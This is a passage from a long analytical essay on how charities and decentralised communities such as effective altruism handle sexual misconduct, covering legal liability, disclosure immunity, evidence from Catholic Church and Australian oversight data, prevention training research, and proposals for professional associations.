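Trustees of an English charity also have duties that apply whether or not anyone sues. Their regulator, the Charity Commission, expects them to take reasonable steps to protect everyone who comes into contact with the charity, including staff and volunteers. They should promptly report serious incidents to the Commission, such as alleged abuse by someone working for the charity. Charities with an income above £25,000 must also declare in their annual return that they have reported all serious incidents.

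The Charity Commission's 2019 inquiry into Oxfam shows what trustees risk by saying too little. When Oxfam investigated its Haiti staff in 2011, it told the Commission about sexual misconduct but said there was no evidence that anyone had abused the people it was there to help. It did not mention emails from someone claiming to be a 13-year-old girl, who alleged that staff had abused her and a friend. Oxfam had doubted that the emails were genuine. The Commission could not establish whether they were, but concluded that Oxfam should have tried harder to find out and should have reported the allegation.

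The Commission found mismanagement and issued an official warning. It concluded that Oxfam's wish to protect its reputation and donor relations had influenced what the charity disclosed. But after the story broke in 2018, Oxfam lost thousands of regular donors within weeks and agreed not to bid for new British government money until it met the government's standards.

American charity directors also owe their organisation reasonable care, and state attorneys general can investigate them. American law imposes no general duty to send a regulator reports like these.

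### Communities with nobody to sue

Many groups in a decentralised community have no legal existence. In the Watford case the school and its parent church body were unincorporated associations, which nobody can sue by name under English law, so the teachers had to sue the head and three of the church body's trustees personally. Some American states let people sue an unincorporated group, but a reading group or house party rarely has any money.

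This creates some bad incentives. An informal host with no assets has little financial reason to vet guests, while a charity with money and insurance is worth suing and so has to be careful about everything it says. The rule in the taekwondo case adds to the problem, because a body that controls who may participate also takes on more responsibility for the participants. American courts can likewise hold an organisation liable for carelessly performing a protective task it volunteered to do. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a central body to offer only advice and leave every decision to someone else.

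That would be a poor reason to do nothing, because a body with no safeguarding would still be responsible for its own staff and events, and would know less about the people it had hired. A body that does safeguarding can limit its liability by saying exactly what it covers, such as its own conferences, and doing that well.

In 2023 a woman who collects reports of sexual assault wrote on the EA Forum that she knew of thirty incidents that might lead to a civil suit against CEA or another organisation in the movement, for sexual assault or defamation. She cautioned that this was speculation without legal advice, but thought each case could take years and cost hundreds of thousands to defend, even if the organisation won. The Community Health team replied that, as far as it knew, most of the people she had accused in the information she sent had no connection to effective altruism. She objected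 that the team had the resources to investigate and that she should not have had to supply more information.

Her count can't establish how many valid claims existed, because an organisation is not liable for an attacker merely because they share a movement's ideas. A claimant would need a further link, such as employment, an event the organisation ran, or a complaint it mishandled. Her point about costs is stronger and also applies to suits by accused people.

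### What reduces the fear of suits

Legislators have tried to encourage disclosure by granting immunity. A 1986 American law shields hospitals and doctors from damages when they discipline a doctor, if they reasonably believed the action would improve care, made a reasonable effort to find the facts, and gave that doctor notice and a fair hearing. It also protects hospitals that report a doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank, unless they know the report is false.

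Critics say that this immunity lets colleagues ruin a competitor. A Texas jury awarded the cardiologist Lawrence Poliner about $366 million over a suspension. The trial judge reduced the award, and in 2008 an appeals court threw it out because the immunity applied. Making immunity depend on a fair hearing is still a good model, since it gives people who want legal protection a reason to hear the other side.

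Immunity does not seem to have led to much disclosure. Hospitals reported far fewer doctors to the data bank than the government had predicted. In 1999 Susan Scheutzow compared states with stronger and weaker protection for peer review and found no sign that stronger protection led to more reports. Most states also protect employers who give honest references, but in 2001 the legal scholar Markita Cooper called these laws "prevalent but irrelevant" because employers kept refusing to comment.

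Fear of lawsuits may only partly explain employers' silence. In 1992 Ramona Paetzold and Steven Willborn found that defamation suits over references were rare and had not become more common, although employers behaved as if they had. Immunity also gives employers no incentive to be candid, so a funder might achieve more by making honest answers a condition of its grants.

A 2019 Texas law is closer to what a decentralised community needs. It protects charities, their staff and their volunteers from liability when they in good faith tell a person's current or prospective employer about an allegation of sexual misconduct that they reasonably believe to be true. Because the law covers allegations as well as findings, it is useful when nobody has had the means to investigate, but it also makes false accusations easier to spread. No published study seems to have measured whether Texas charities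 now disclose more.

Insurance helps with the cost of a suit, but organisers need to read the exclusions. A general liability policy often covers defamation unless the speaker knew the statement was false. Many policies exclude or limit claims about sexual abuse, and insurers that cover them may require background checks, training and a written complaints procedure. These requirements can improve safeguarding in a small charity that would otherwise have no procedure. Insurers usually want to be told quickly about a possible claim and may forbid the organisation to admit fault without their agreement, so a charity should ask how it can apologise to a victim without losing its cover.

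Written consent is the simplest protection. An application form for a job, grant or conference can ask the applicant to let named organisations disclose findings of misconduct and to let the recipient keep the answers. In most American states, consent is a defence to defamation as long as the reply stays within what the person agreed to. Consent is also a defence to defamation in England. Under data protection law there, however, consent may not count as freely given if refusing it would lose the applicant the job, so the organisation should have another lawful basis for using the information.

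Event hosts could adapt the wording of the aid agencies' disclosure scheme. By 2023, its members had reported no upheld complaints or lawsuits arising directly from it. But a conference guest has less to gain than a job applicant and may refuse to sign.

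## Measuring whether a safeguarding system reduces harm

An organisation that adds a hotline, a code of conduct or a disclosure form will want to know whether fewer people get hurt. Most organisations count complaints, but the number of complaints depends on trust as well as on harm. If people come to trust a new contact person, they will report incidents they would once have kept to themselves, so complaints can rise while harm falls. An office may also receive no complaints because nobody trusts it.

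### Why a recent fall may be an illusion

The survivors who spoke to Australia's royal commission had taken 23.9 years on average to disclose their abuse. Suppose an institution has 100 incidents of abuse a year for fifty years, every victim eventually reports, and victims who haven't yet reported have the same chance of doing so each year. With an average delay of 23.9 years, the share of victims who report within t years is 1 − e^(−t/23.9).

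| Years since the abuse | Actual incidents in that year | Incidents reported by now |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100 | 85 |
| 35 | 100 | 77 |
| 25 | 100 | 65 |
| 15 | 100 | 47 |
| 5 | 100 | 19 |

A plot of the reported incidents by year would appear to show abuse falling by more than three quarters, although nothing had changed. Reporting gaps this large occur in real institutions. Terry and colleagues found that by 1985, Catholic dioceses in the United States had heard of only a small fraction of the abuse now known to have happened by then.

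Reports can also rise long after abuse has become rarer. American dioceses and religious orders judged 6,621 allegations credible in the first decade of a yearly survey that began in 2004, and 9,655 in the second, an increase of 46% (The Christian Post's *US Catholics paid $5 billion for sexual abuse over 20 years*). Yet 92% of the abuse in these allegations had begun by 1989 (The Evangelist's *Real change*). The survey's researchers attributed the increase partly to lawsuits, state investigations and longer time limits for suing (Catholic News Agency, 2025).

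A better method is to ask a random sample of people, in confidence, what has happened to them, as the US military does. Australian researchers led by Ben Mathews surveyed about 8,500 people in 2021 and found that roughly one in 250 had been sexually abused as a child by an adult in a religious organisation. The figure was higher among older men than younger ones, which suggests a real decline. Some young people will hide abuse even from a confidential survey, but the survey can still count victims who aren't ready to confront the institution.

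### The fall in abuse by Catholic priests

The longest record of a decline in abuse within one institution comes from the Catholic Church in the United States. Terry and colleagues counted 1.3 priests accused of abusing a child per 100 in service in 1960, 8.65 in 1980 and 2.2 in 1990, dating each accusation by the year of the alleged offence. The number of incidents rose and fell in much the same way in all 14 of the Church's regions. By 1990, twelve years before the bishops adopted their national reforms, the Dallas Charter, the accusation rate had fallen by about three quarters from its 1980 level.

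Delay alone can't explain this. If it did, the peak would move forward as more recent victims spoke up. Among the 2004 accusations against diocesan priests, the most common period for the abuse was 1970–74. In USCCB's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers 103 credible allegations with a known date, it was 1975–79, a shift of only about five years in two decades. Of those 103 cases, 20 began in 1980–84 and only five in 1985–89, although victims from both periods have had roughly forty years to come forward.

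The formula above gives another check. If abuse had continued at a constant rate since 1950, with the same pattern of delay, about two thirds of the allegations made in 2025 would concern abuse since 2000, but only three of the 103 do. This check is weaker because the formula assumes that a victim is as likely to report in the first year as in the thirtieth, whereas many wait until middle age. Jonathon Wiggins, who leads the yearly survey, says in *CARA finds substantial decline in credible allegations against clergy* (La Rosa, 2025) that if abuse is going on now, "we might not hear about it for 20 years". The fall in abuse in the 1980s is therefore much more certain than its apparent near-disappearance since 2000.

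All these figures come from the Church's own files and cover only abuse of minors by clergy. They leave out abuse by lay teachers and abuse of adults, such as trainee priests, who are more like the people an intellectual community has to protect.

It is harder to establish why abuse fell. Terry and colleagues credit campaigning by victims, discussion at the bishops' annual meetings and changes in how dioceses responded. They also point out that crime, divorce and drug use rose in the 1960s and 1970s and later declined. Critics nicknamed this the "blame Woodstock" explanation because it seemed to shift responsibility from the bishops to the sexual revolution. Many things rose and fell in those decades, so the similarity is weak evidence of a common cause. But a wider trend probably helped later. David Finkelhor and Lisa Jones found that confirmed child sexual abuse fell by about 60% nationwide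 between 1992 and 2010, mostly in places the bishops' rules did not cover.

The Charter may still have prevented some abuse. It requires background checks, training, a review board with a lay majority in each diocese, and permanent removal after one established offence. In the 2025 survey year, no accused priest or deacon remained in active ministry during an investigation. Dioceses permanently removed or retired ten accused priests and deacons that year, though nobody can say how many of them would have abused again.

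### What the Catholic audits can detect

Outside auditors check every year whether dioceses follow the Charter. In 2025 the firm StoneBridge audited 61 of the 196 dioceses, in person or remotely. It found one diocese in breach because its review board had not met since October 2023. Some other review boards had problems such as too few meetings and members who were unsure of their duties. Audits are voluntary, but every diocese had undergone at least one by the end of 2025. The auditors do not verify the dioceses' training figures.

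Victims' groups distrusted the audits from the start. An early round found that 90% of dioceses complied, but the auditors had interviewed people the bishops recommended. One critic called the audit "the bishops grading themselves" (Baptist News Global).

According to *America*, audits of Catholic dioceses relied on what the dioceses recorded and reported about themselves. In 2011 a grand jury reported that the Philadelphia archdiocese had kept 37 priests in ministry despite accusations of abuse or inappropriate behaviour. The archdiocese had just passed its audit "with flying colors" (news report reposted by Clerical Whispers, 2011). Its spokeswoman said the bishops' questionnaire had not covered the grand jury's "qualitative issues of concern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Abuse cases raise doubt about claims in dioceses' annual reports* (2011)). After a former official accused the archdiocese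 of St Paul and Minneapolis of mishandling cases, the head of the bishops' review board acknowledged that other dioceses might have problems the audits had missed.

An auditor who checks only whether a review board exists can't tell whether the bishop ignores its advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) concluded that parish priests had borne the consequences of reform while bishops had largely escaped them. CHILD USA, a group that campaigns for stronger child protection laws, similarly objects to leaving each bishop in charge of the rules without stronger independent oversight (National Catholic Reporter).

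The audit's count of allegations made by minors comes closer to measuring current harm. Of the 1,070 allegations that dioceses received in the year to June 2025, 24 came from people who were still minors. By the end of that period, dioceses had substantiated four of these, rejected seven and were still investigating 13. Because these allegations are necessarily recent, an increase would be an early warning, but a low number is weak evidence that little abuse is occurring, since most victims don't report it until adulthood. John Jay College, whose researchers produced the earlier studies, is now examining credible allegations of abuse since 2010.

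### Australia's outside overseers

Several Australian states have reportable conduct schemes, in which an organisation investigates its own staff and an outside body with legal powers oversees each investigation. In Victoria, the head of a school, church or other covered organisation has three days to notify the overseer of an allegation involving a child. The organisation then investigates and reports its findings and its response to the overseer. The overseer can also investigate for itself, but rarely does. The scheme covers behaviour that falls short of a crime, which a criminal record check would miss.

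Victoria's Commission for Children and Young People, which oversees the state's scheme, received 1,892 notifications in 2023–24, 136% more than in the scheme's first year (*Surge in notifications of alleged child abuse*, 2024), and 2,232 the next year (*Commission's work drives increased accountability of organisations*, 2025). In 2024–25, New South Wales had 2,836, up 69% over three years (Alston, *NSW child-safety watchdog faces rising reportable conduct workload*, 2026), and Tasmania had 567 (OIR, 2025). The Victorian commission called its increase a cause for both optimism and concern, which is fair because notifications rise both when there is more abuse and when organisations comply better with the scheme.

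Across all sectors in Victoria, organisations substantiated 51% of sexual offence allegations and 48% of those about other sexual misconduct (AAP's *Abuse claims surge against childcare, pre-school staff*), so the rise in reports was not just a rise in unfounded ones. The share that was well founded may be higher, since the acting commissioner, Meena Singh, said that some organisations were reluctant to substantiate complaints even when the evidence supported them (Ta Nea). An overseer can detect this reluctance by reading the file, but not by only checking that a complaints policy exists.

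Two reviews have examined Victoria's scheme. The first, which the law required after five years, found the scheme "largely operating as intended" and identified 32 possible improvements, according to the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing's *Reportable Conduct Scheme review*. The review drew on consultation, 180 survey responses and 35 submissions, so it could show what participants thought of the scheme but not whether children were safer.

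The second, which was more critical, followed in 2025 after police charged a Melbourne childcare worker with abusing young children. By then the overseer was responsible for about 12,000 organisations and had received 8,122 notifications in seven years, but 85% of investigations got low or minimal oversight, according to the Victorian Government's *Overhaul the Working with Children Check and Reportable Conduct schemes*. The overseer also had little power to pass unsubstantiated allegations to the officials who decide who may work with children, so those officials could be unaware of several worrying reports about one person. Victoria has since moved the scheme to another regulator, partly to close that gap (Colin Biggers & Paisley, 2026).

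Nobody has measured whether these schemes reduce abuse. The states adopted them at different times, from New South Wales in 1999 to Queensland in 2026, so researchers could compare young adults who grew up with a scheme with those who grew up without one. They would need a large survey, because abuse by an organisation's staff is a small part of all child abuse.

### Aid agencies after 2018

Aid agencies hired safeguarding staff, opened hotlines and rewrote their policies after the Oxfam scandal. In 2018 a committee of British MPs had accused the sector of "complacency verging on complicity". In 2019 an independent commission appointed by Oxfam described bullying, abuses of power and staff who did not trust the complaints system.

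The clearest test of the new promises was the response by the World Health Organization (WHO) and other agencies to the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020. In September 2020, reporters from The New Humanitarian and the Thomson Reuters Foundation published accounts from 51 women who said that men identifying themselves as aid workers had exploited or abused them, often by demanding sex in return for jobs. An independent commission later identified 83 alleged perpetrators and established that 21 of them had worked for the WHO, which already had rules against such conduct. The journalists found the women by seeking them out, which is a good reason to distrust an agency that cites a low number of complaints as proof of safety.

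Oxfam's later history is more ambiguous. In February 2021 the Charity Commission was satisfied with Oxfam's reforms and ended its special supervision of the charity. In April the British government again stopped Oxfam from bidding for new aid money because of allegations against staff in Congo. The reforms may have failed there, or they may have led staff to report misconduct that would once have stayed hidden. Britain's aid watchdog could not answer such questions for the whole sector because it found no reliable data on outcomes.

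### Training, bystanders and codes of conduct

Training is easier to test, since an organisation can train some people and not others. A 2024 review by Roni Porat and colleagues covered nearly 300 studies of programmes to prevent sexual violence. Many programmes changed what people knew or believed, but those changes had little or no connection with reductions in violence committed or suffered. A trainer who hands out a questionnaire at the end of the day will therefore often see an improvement that is a poor guide to later behaviour.

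Some training may backfire. Shereen Bingham and Lisa Scherer studied an anti-harassment programme for university employees in 2001 and found that men who had taken part were less likely than others to recognise coercion as harassment, and less willing to report it.

A 2019 study by the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev covered 805 American companies over 32 years. They reasoned that harassment drives women out, so a programme that works should lead to more women in management. Companies had more women managers after they trained managers to notice trouble and step in. They had fewer after training ordinary employees in what the rules forbid, and also fewer after introducing formal grievance procedures, perhaps because complainants suffered retaliation. The number of women managers is an indirect measure of harassment, and companies that train managers may differ in other ways,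 but the result is a reason not to assume that having a complaints procedure does good.

Bystander training teaches people to intervene when they see a risky situation, for example by interrupting a man who is steering a very drunk woman out of a party. In 2019, Heather Hensman Kettrey and colleagues combined the results of controlled studies of students. The training made participants intervene more often for some months, but it had no detectable effect on whether they committed assault themselves. Changing that was never its main purpose, and few studies have measured whether the people around the trainees became safer.

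Ann Coker and colleagues published a trial in 2017 that tested whether a bystander programme called Green Dot reduced sexual violence in 26 Kentucky high schools. Half the schools received the programme, and by the third and fourth years their students reported less sexual violence than students in the other schools. The researchers surveyed whole schools instead of only the trainees, so they could detect a benefit to people who had never attended a session. They also followed the schools for years, and a shorter study would have missed most of the effect.

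The largest reduction in assault came from a different kind of course, which taught women to recognise danger and resist it. Charlene Senn and colleagues randomly assigned 893 first-year women at three Canadian universities to either the twelve-hour course or a session with brochures. Over the following year, 5.2% of the women who took the course reported a completed rape, compared with 9.8% of the others. The course protects the women who take it but does nothing about the men who might attack them, and nobody measured whether those men attacked other women instead.

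Codes of conduct have much less evidence behind them. Alicia Foxx and colleagues looked at 195 biology conferences in 2019 and found that only 24% had a code, and many of those codes did not mention sexual misconduct. They did not measure incidents, and no good study seems to have compared harassment at conferences with and without a code. A code may still be worth having because an organiser can point to it when removing someone, but that is an argument more about fairness than prevention.

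### Which ingredients made the difference

Several measures appear repeatedly in places where abuse fell or where a reform looks promising. Most organisations adopted several at once, often during a scandal, so the effect of each is hard to isolate.

| Ingredient | Reason to think it helps | What obscures its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outside oversight | An overseer can challenge a weak or self-serving inquiry | No Australian state has measured harm before and after |
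| Rules against being alone with children | Abusers usually need privacy | Organisations brought them in alongside training and checks |
| Removal after one substantiated offence | A known offender loses access through the role | In the Church, most of the fall came before the rule |
| Publicity | Victims learn they are not alone, and leaders fear exposure | It usually arrives together with lawsuits |
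| Lawsuits | Ignoring abuse becomes expensive | They also bring old cases to light, so counts go up |

The rule against being alone with children has the most direct rationale. Terry and colleagues found that abusive priests commonly created chances to be alone with minors, for example on retreats. The Boy Scouts of America began requiring at least two adults on trips in the late 1980s, and most of the roughly 82,000 people who later filed abuse claims described events from earlier decades. The rule may have reduced abuse, but the reporting delay shown in the first table could also explain this pattern. An equivalent rule for adults would have to be narrower, such as not letting a mentor share a room with a student.

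Publicity and lawsuits came early enough that they could explain part of the decline in the Catholic case. The prosecution of the Louisiana priest Gilbert Gauthe, and the suits by his victims' families, drew national attention in 1984 and 1985. But the accusation rate peaked around 1980, so some other cause must have started the decline. Researchers might separate the effect of lawsuits from that of publicity by comparing American states that extended the time limits for suing with those that did not, though they would again have to wait years for victims to speak.

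No one has shown that general awareness training, codes of conduct on their own, or audits of paperwork reduce harm. Few researchers have looked for an effect of codes or audits, so either might help a little. Psychological tests have no demonstrated effect either, at least in the form the Church could have used. Accused priests did not differ significantly from other priests on the tests Terry and colleagues examined, so screening candidates with those tests would have missed most of the priests who were later accused.

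### What effective altruism has counted

The communities around effective altruism and AI safety have much more limited data. The most complete count is still Wise's list of 19 cases from roughly 2021, which has 20 entries. The team barred two people from conferences and helped vote a third out of a Facebook group.

At least three of the cases concerned events from years earlier, so this small count mixes old harm with new. The pandemic had also moved many events online that year, though Wise thought the period was fairly typical. Her later figure of about 20 complaints a year can't show whether the movement became safer, because its membership changed and people's willingness to complain presumably did too.

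The research group Rethink Priorities has used its EA Survey to ask members how satisfied they are with the community. A question about satisfaction can't replace one about harassment, and the survey misses anyone who left because of harassment. The volunteers who began collecting accounts from people in AI safety in October 2026 may find repeated failures at particular organisations, but they can't calculate a rate from people who choose to write in.

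A survey of moderate size could detect a large fall in harassment. If 4% of members experience harassment in a year and a new system halves that rate, surveying random samples of about 1,100 people before the change and 1,100 after it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A movement-wide survey could reach that many people, but a survey of a single retreat could not. The survey should ask about specific acts instead of "harassment", because members who learn more about harassment may apply the word to more of their experiences. It should also include people who have recently left. Serious violence is far too rare for a survey of this size to measure.

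### Whether to become a professional association

In 2024 the chair of Effective Altruism Australia proposed on the EA Forum that national groups become professional associations. The proposal was tentative and was not made on behalf of the group's board. Students might join free or for about $20, members might elect their association's board, and each association would have its own investigators. The chair imagined such a body investigating Bankman-Fried, ending his membership and publicly rebuking him. The chair estimated a 75% chance that associations would cut the usual wait for an investigation's results from more than six months to less than six months.

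Supporters thought membership would make responsibilities clearer. When someone with loose ties to the movement does harm, its members can argue about whether he was ever one of them. An association could say that it had expelled him or that he had never joined. It might also have more legitimacy than CEA. In 2016 CEA's leaders considered banning someone from the EA Forum for three months and worried that they had no right to, because the forum seemed to belong to the whole community. Members who had agreed to a code and elected its enforcers would have less reason to complain of overreach.

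Members could also agree, when they join, that the association may investigate complaints about them, finish an inquiry even if they resign, and share its findings with other organisers. This would give the association some of the written consent that makes disclosure legally safer, a practical advantage that the forum discussion did not explore.

Critics doubted that effective altruism was a profession. A medical association admits people with medical degrees, whereas a newcomer to effective altruism may have completed only an eight-week reading group. Some commenters thought the model would suit a field such as AI safety better, because more of its members do similar work for a living. The post's example was Australian psychology, which has at least three associations. A psychologist who loses membership of one can still practise unless the government's registration board intervenes, and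 AI safety has no such board.

Capture is a more serious risk. The chair acknowledged that large funders might expect seats on the board and that elections could bring painful politics. A popular member accused of misconduct might have more votes behind him than the person who complained. Membership fees would provide little independence. At EA Norway, which already charges them, they have roughly covered the cost of the annual assembly, while a CEA grant has provided most of the money. Elections also do not guarantee action. Southern Baptist delegates voted overwhelmingly in favor of a list of abusive ministers, but their leaders never published it.

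Other critics feared that an association would police opinion. One predicted compulsory training and penalties for departing from the official position, which would make the movement look more like a cult. Professional bodies do sometimes discipline members for their speech. In 2022 Ontario's regulator of psychologists ordered Jordan Peterson to take coaching over his public statements, and the courts upheld the order. Its supporters saw it as protecting the profession's standing, while Peterson's supporters saw it as censorship. Such a power would do more harm in an intellectual community, because members need to be free to say that its leaders are wrong. The rules could cover only conduct such as harassment, threats and fraud, but a board under pressure from newspapers or donors would be tempted to widen them.

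The most dangerous people might never join an association, or might leave as soon as its rules became inconvenient. Sam Kirchner had already left PauseAI US when the alarm at OpenAI began, and LaSota's circle continued for years after community organisations had shut it out. An association would have more influence over an ambitious researcher who harasses students, because he wants the jobs, invitations and introductions that its members control. It would have that influence only if organisers checked membership, and those checks would make the community harder to enter for newcomers who haven't joined.

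Some groups have already tried a milder version. EA Germany has about 100 members who elect its board, but they pay no fee and its programmes are open to everyone. A commenter who described this arrangement thought it encouraged transparency but probably changed little of what the group did. In Norway, anyone aged 15 or over who supports the group's goals can join for a small fee, according to *Don't panic about democracy in EA*. Neither group can end a member's career, as some professions can, but researchers could still compare countries with and without elected boards, which nobody seems to have done. They could ask people in each how often they had experienced harassment, whether they had reported it, and how long they had waited for an answer.
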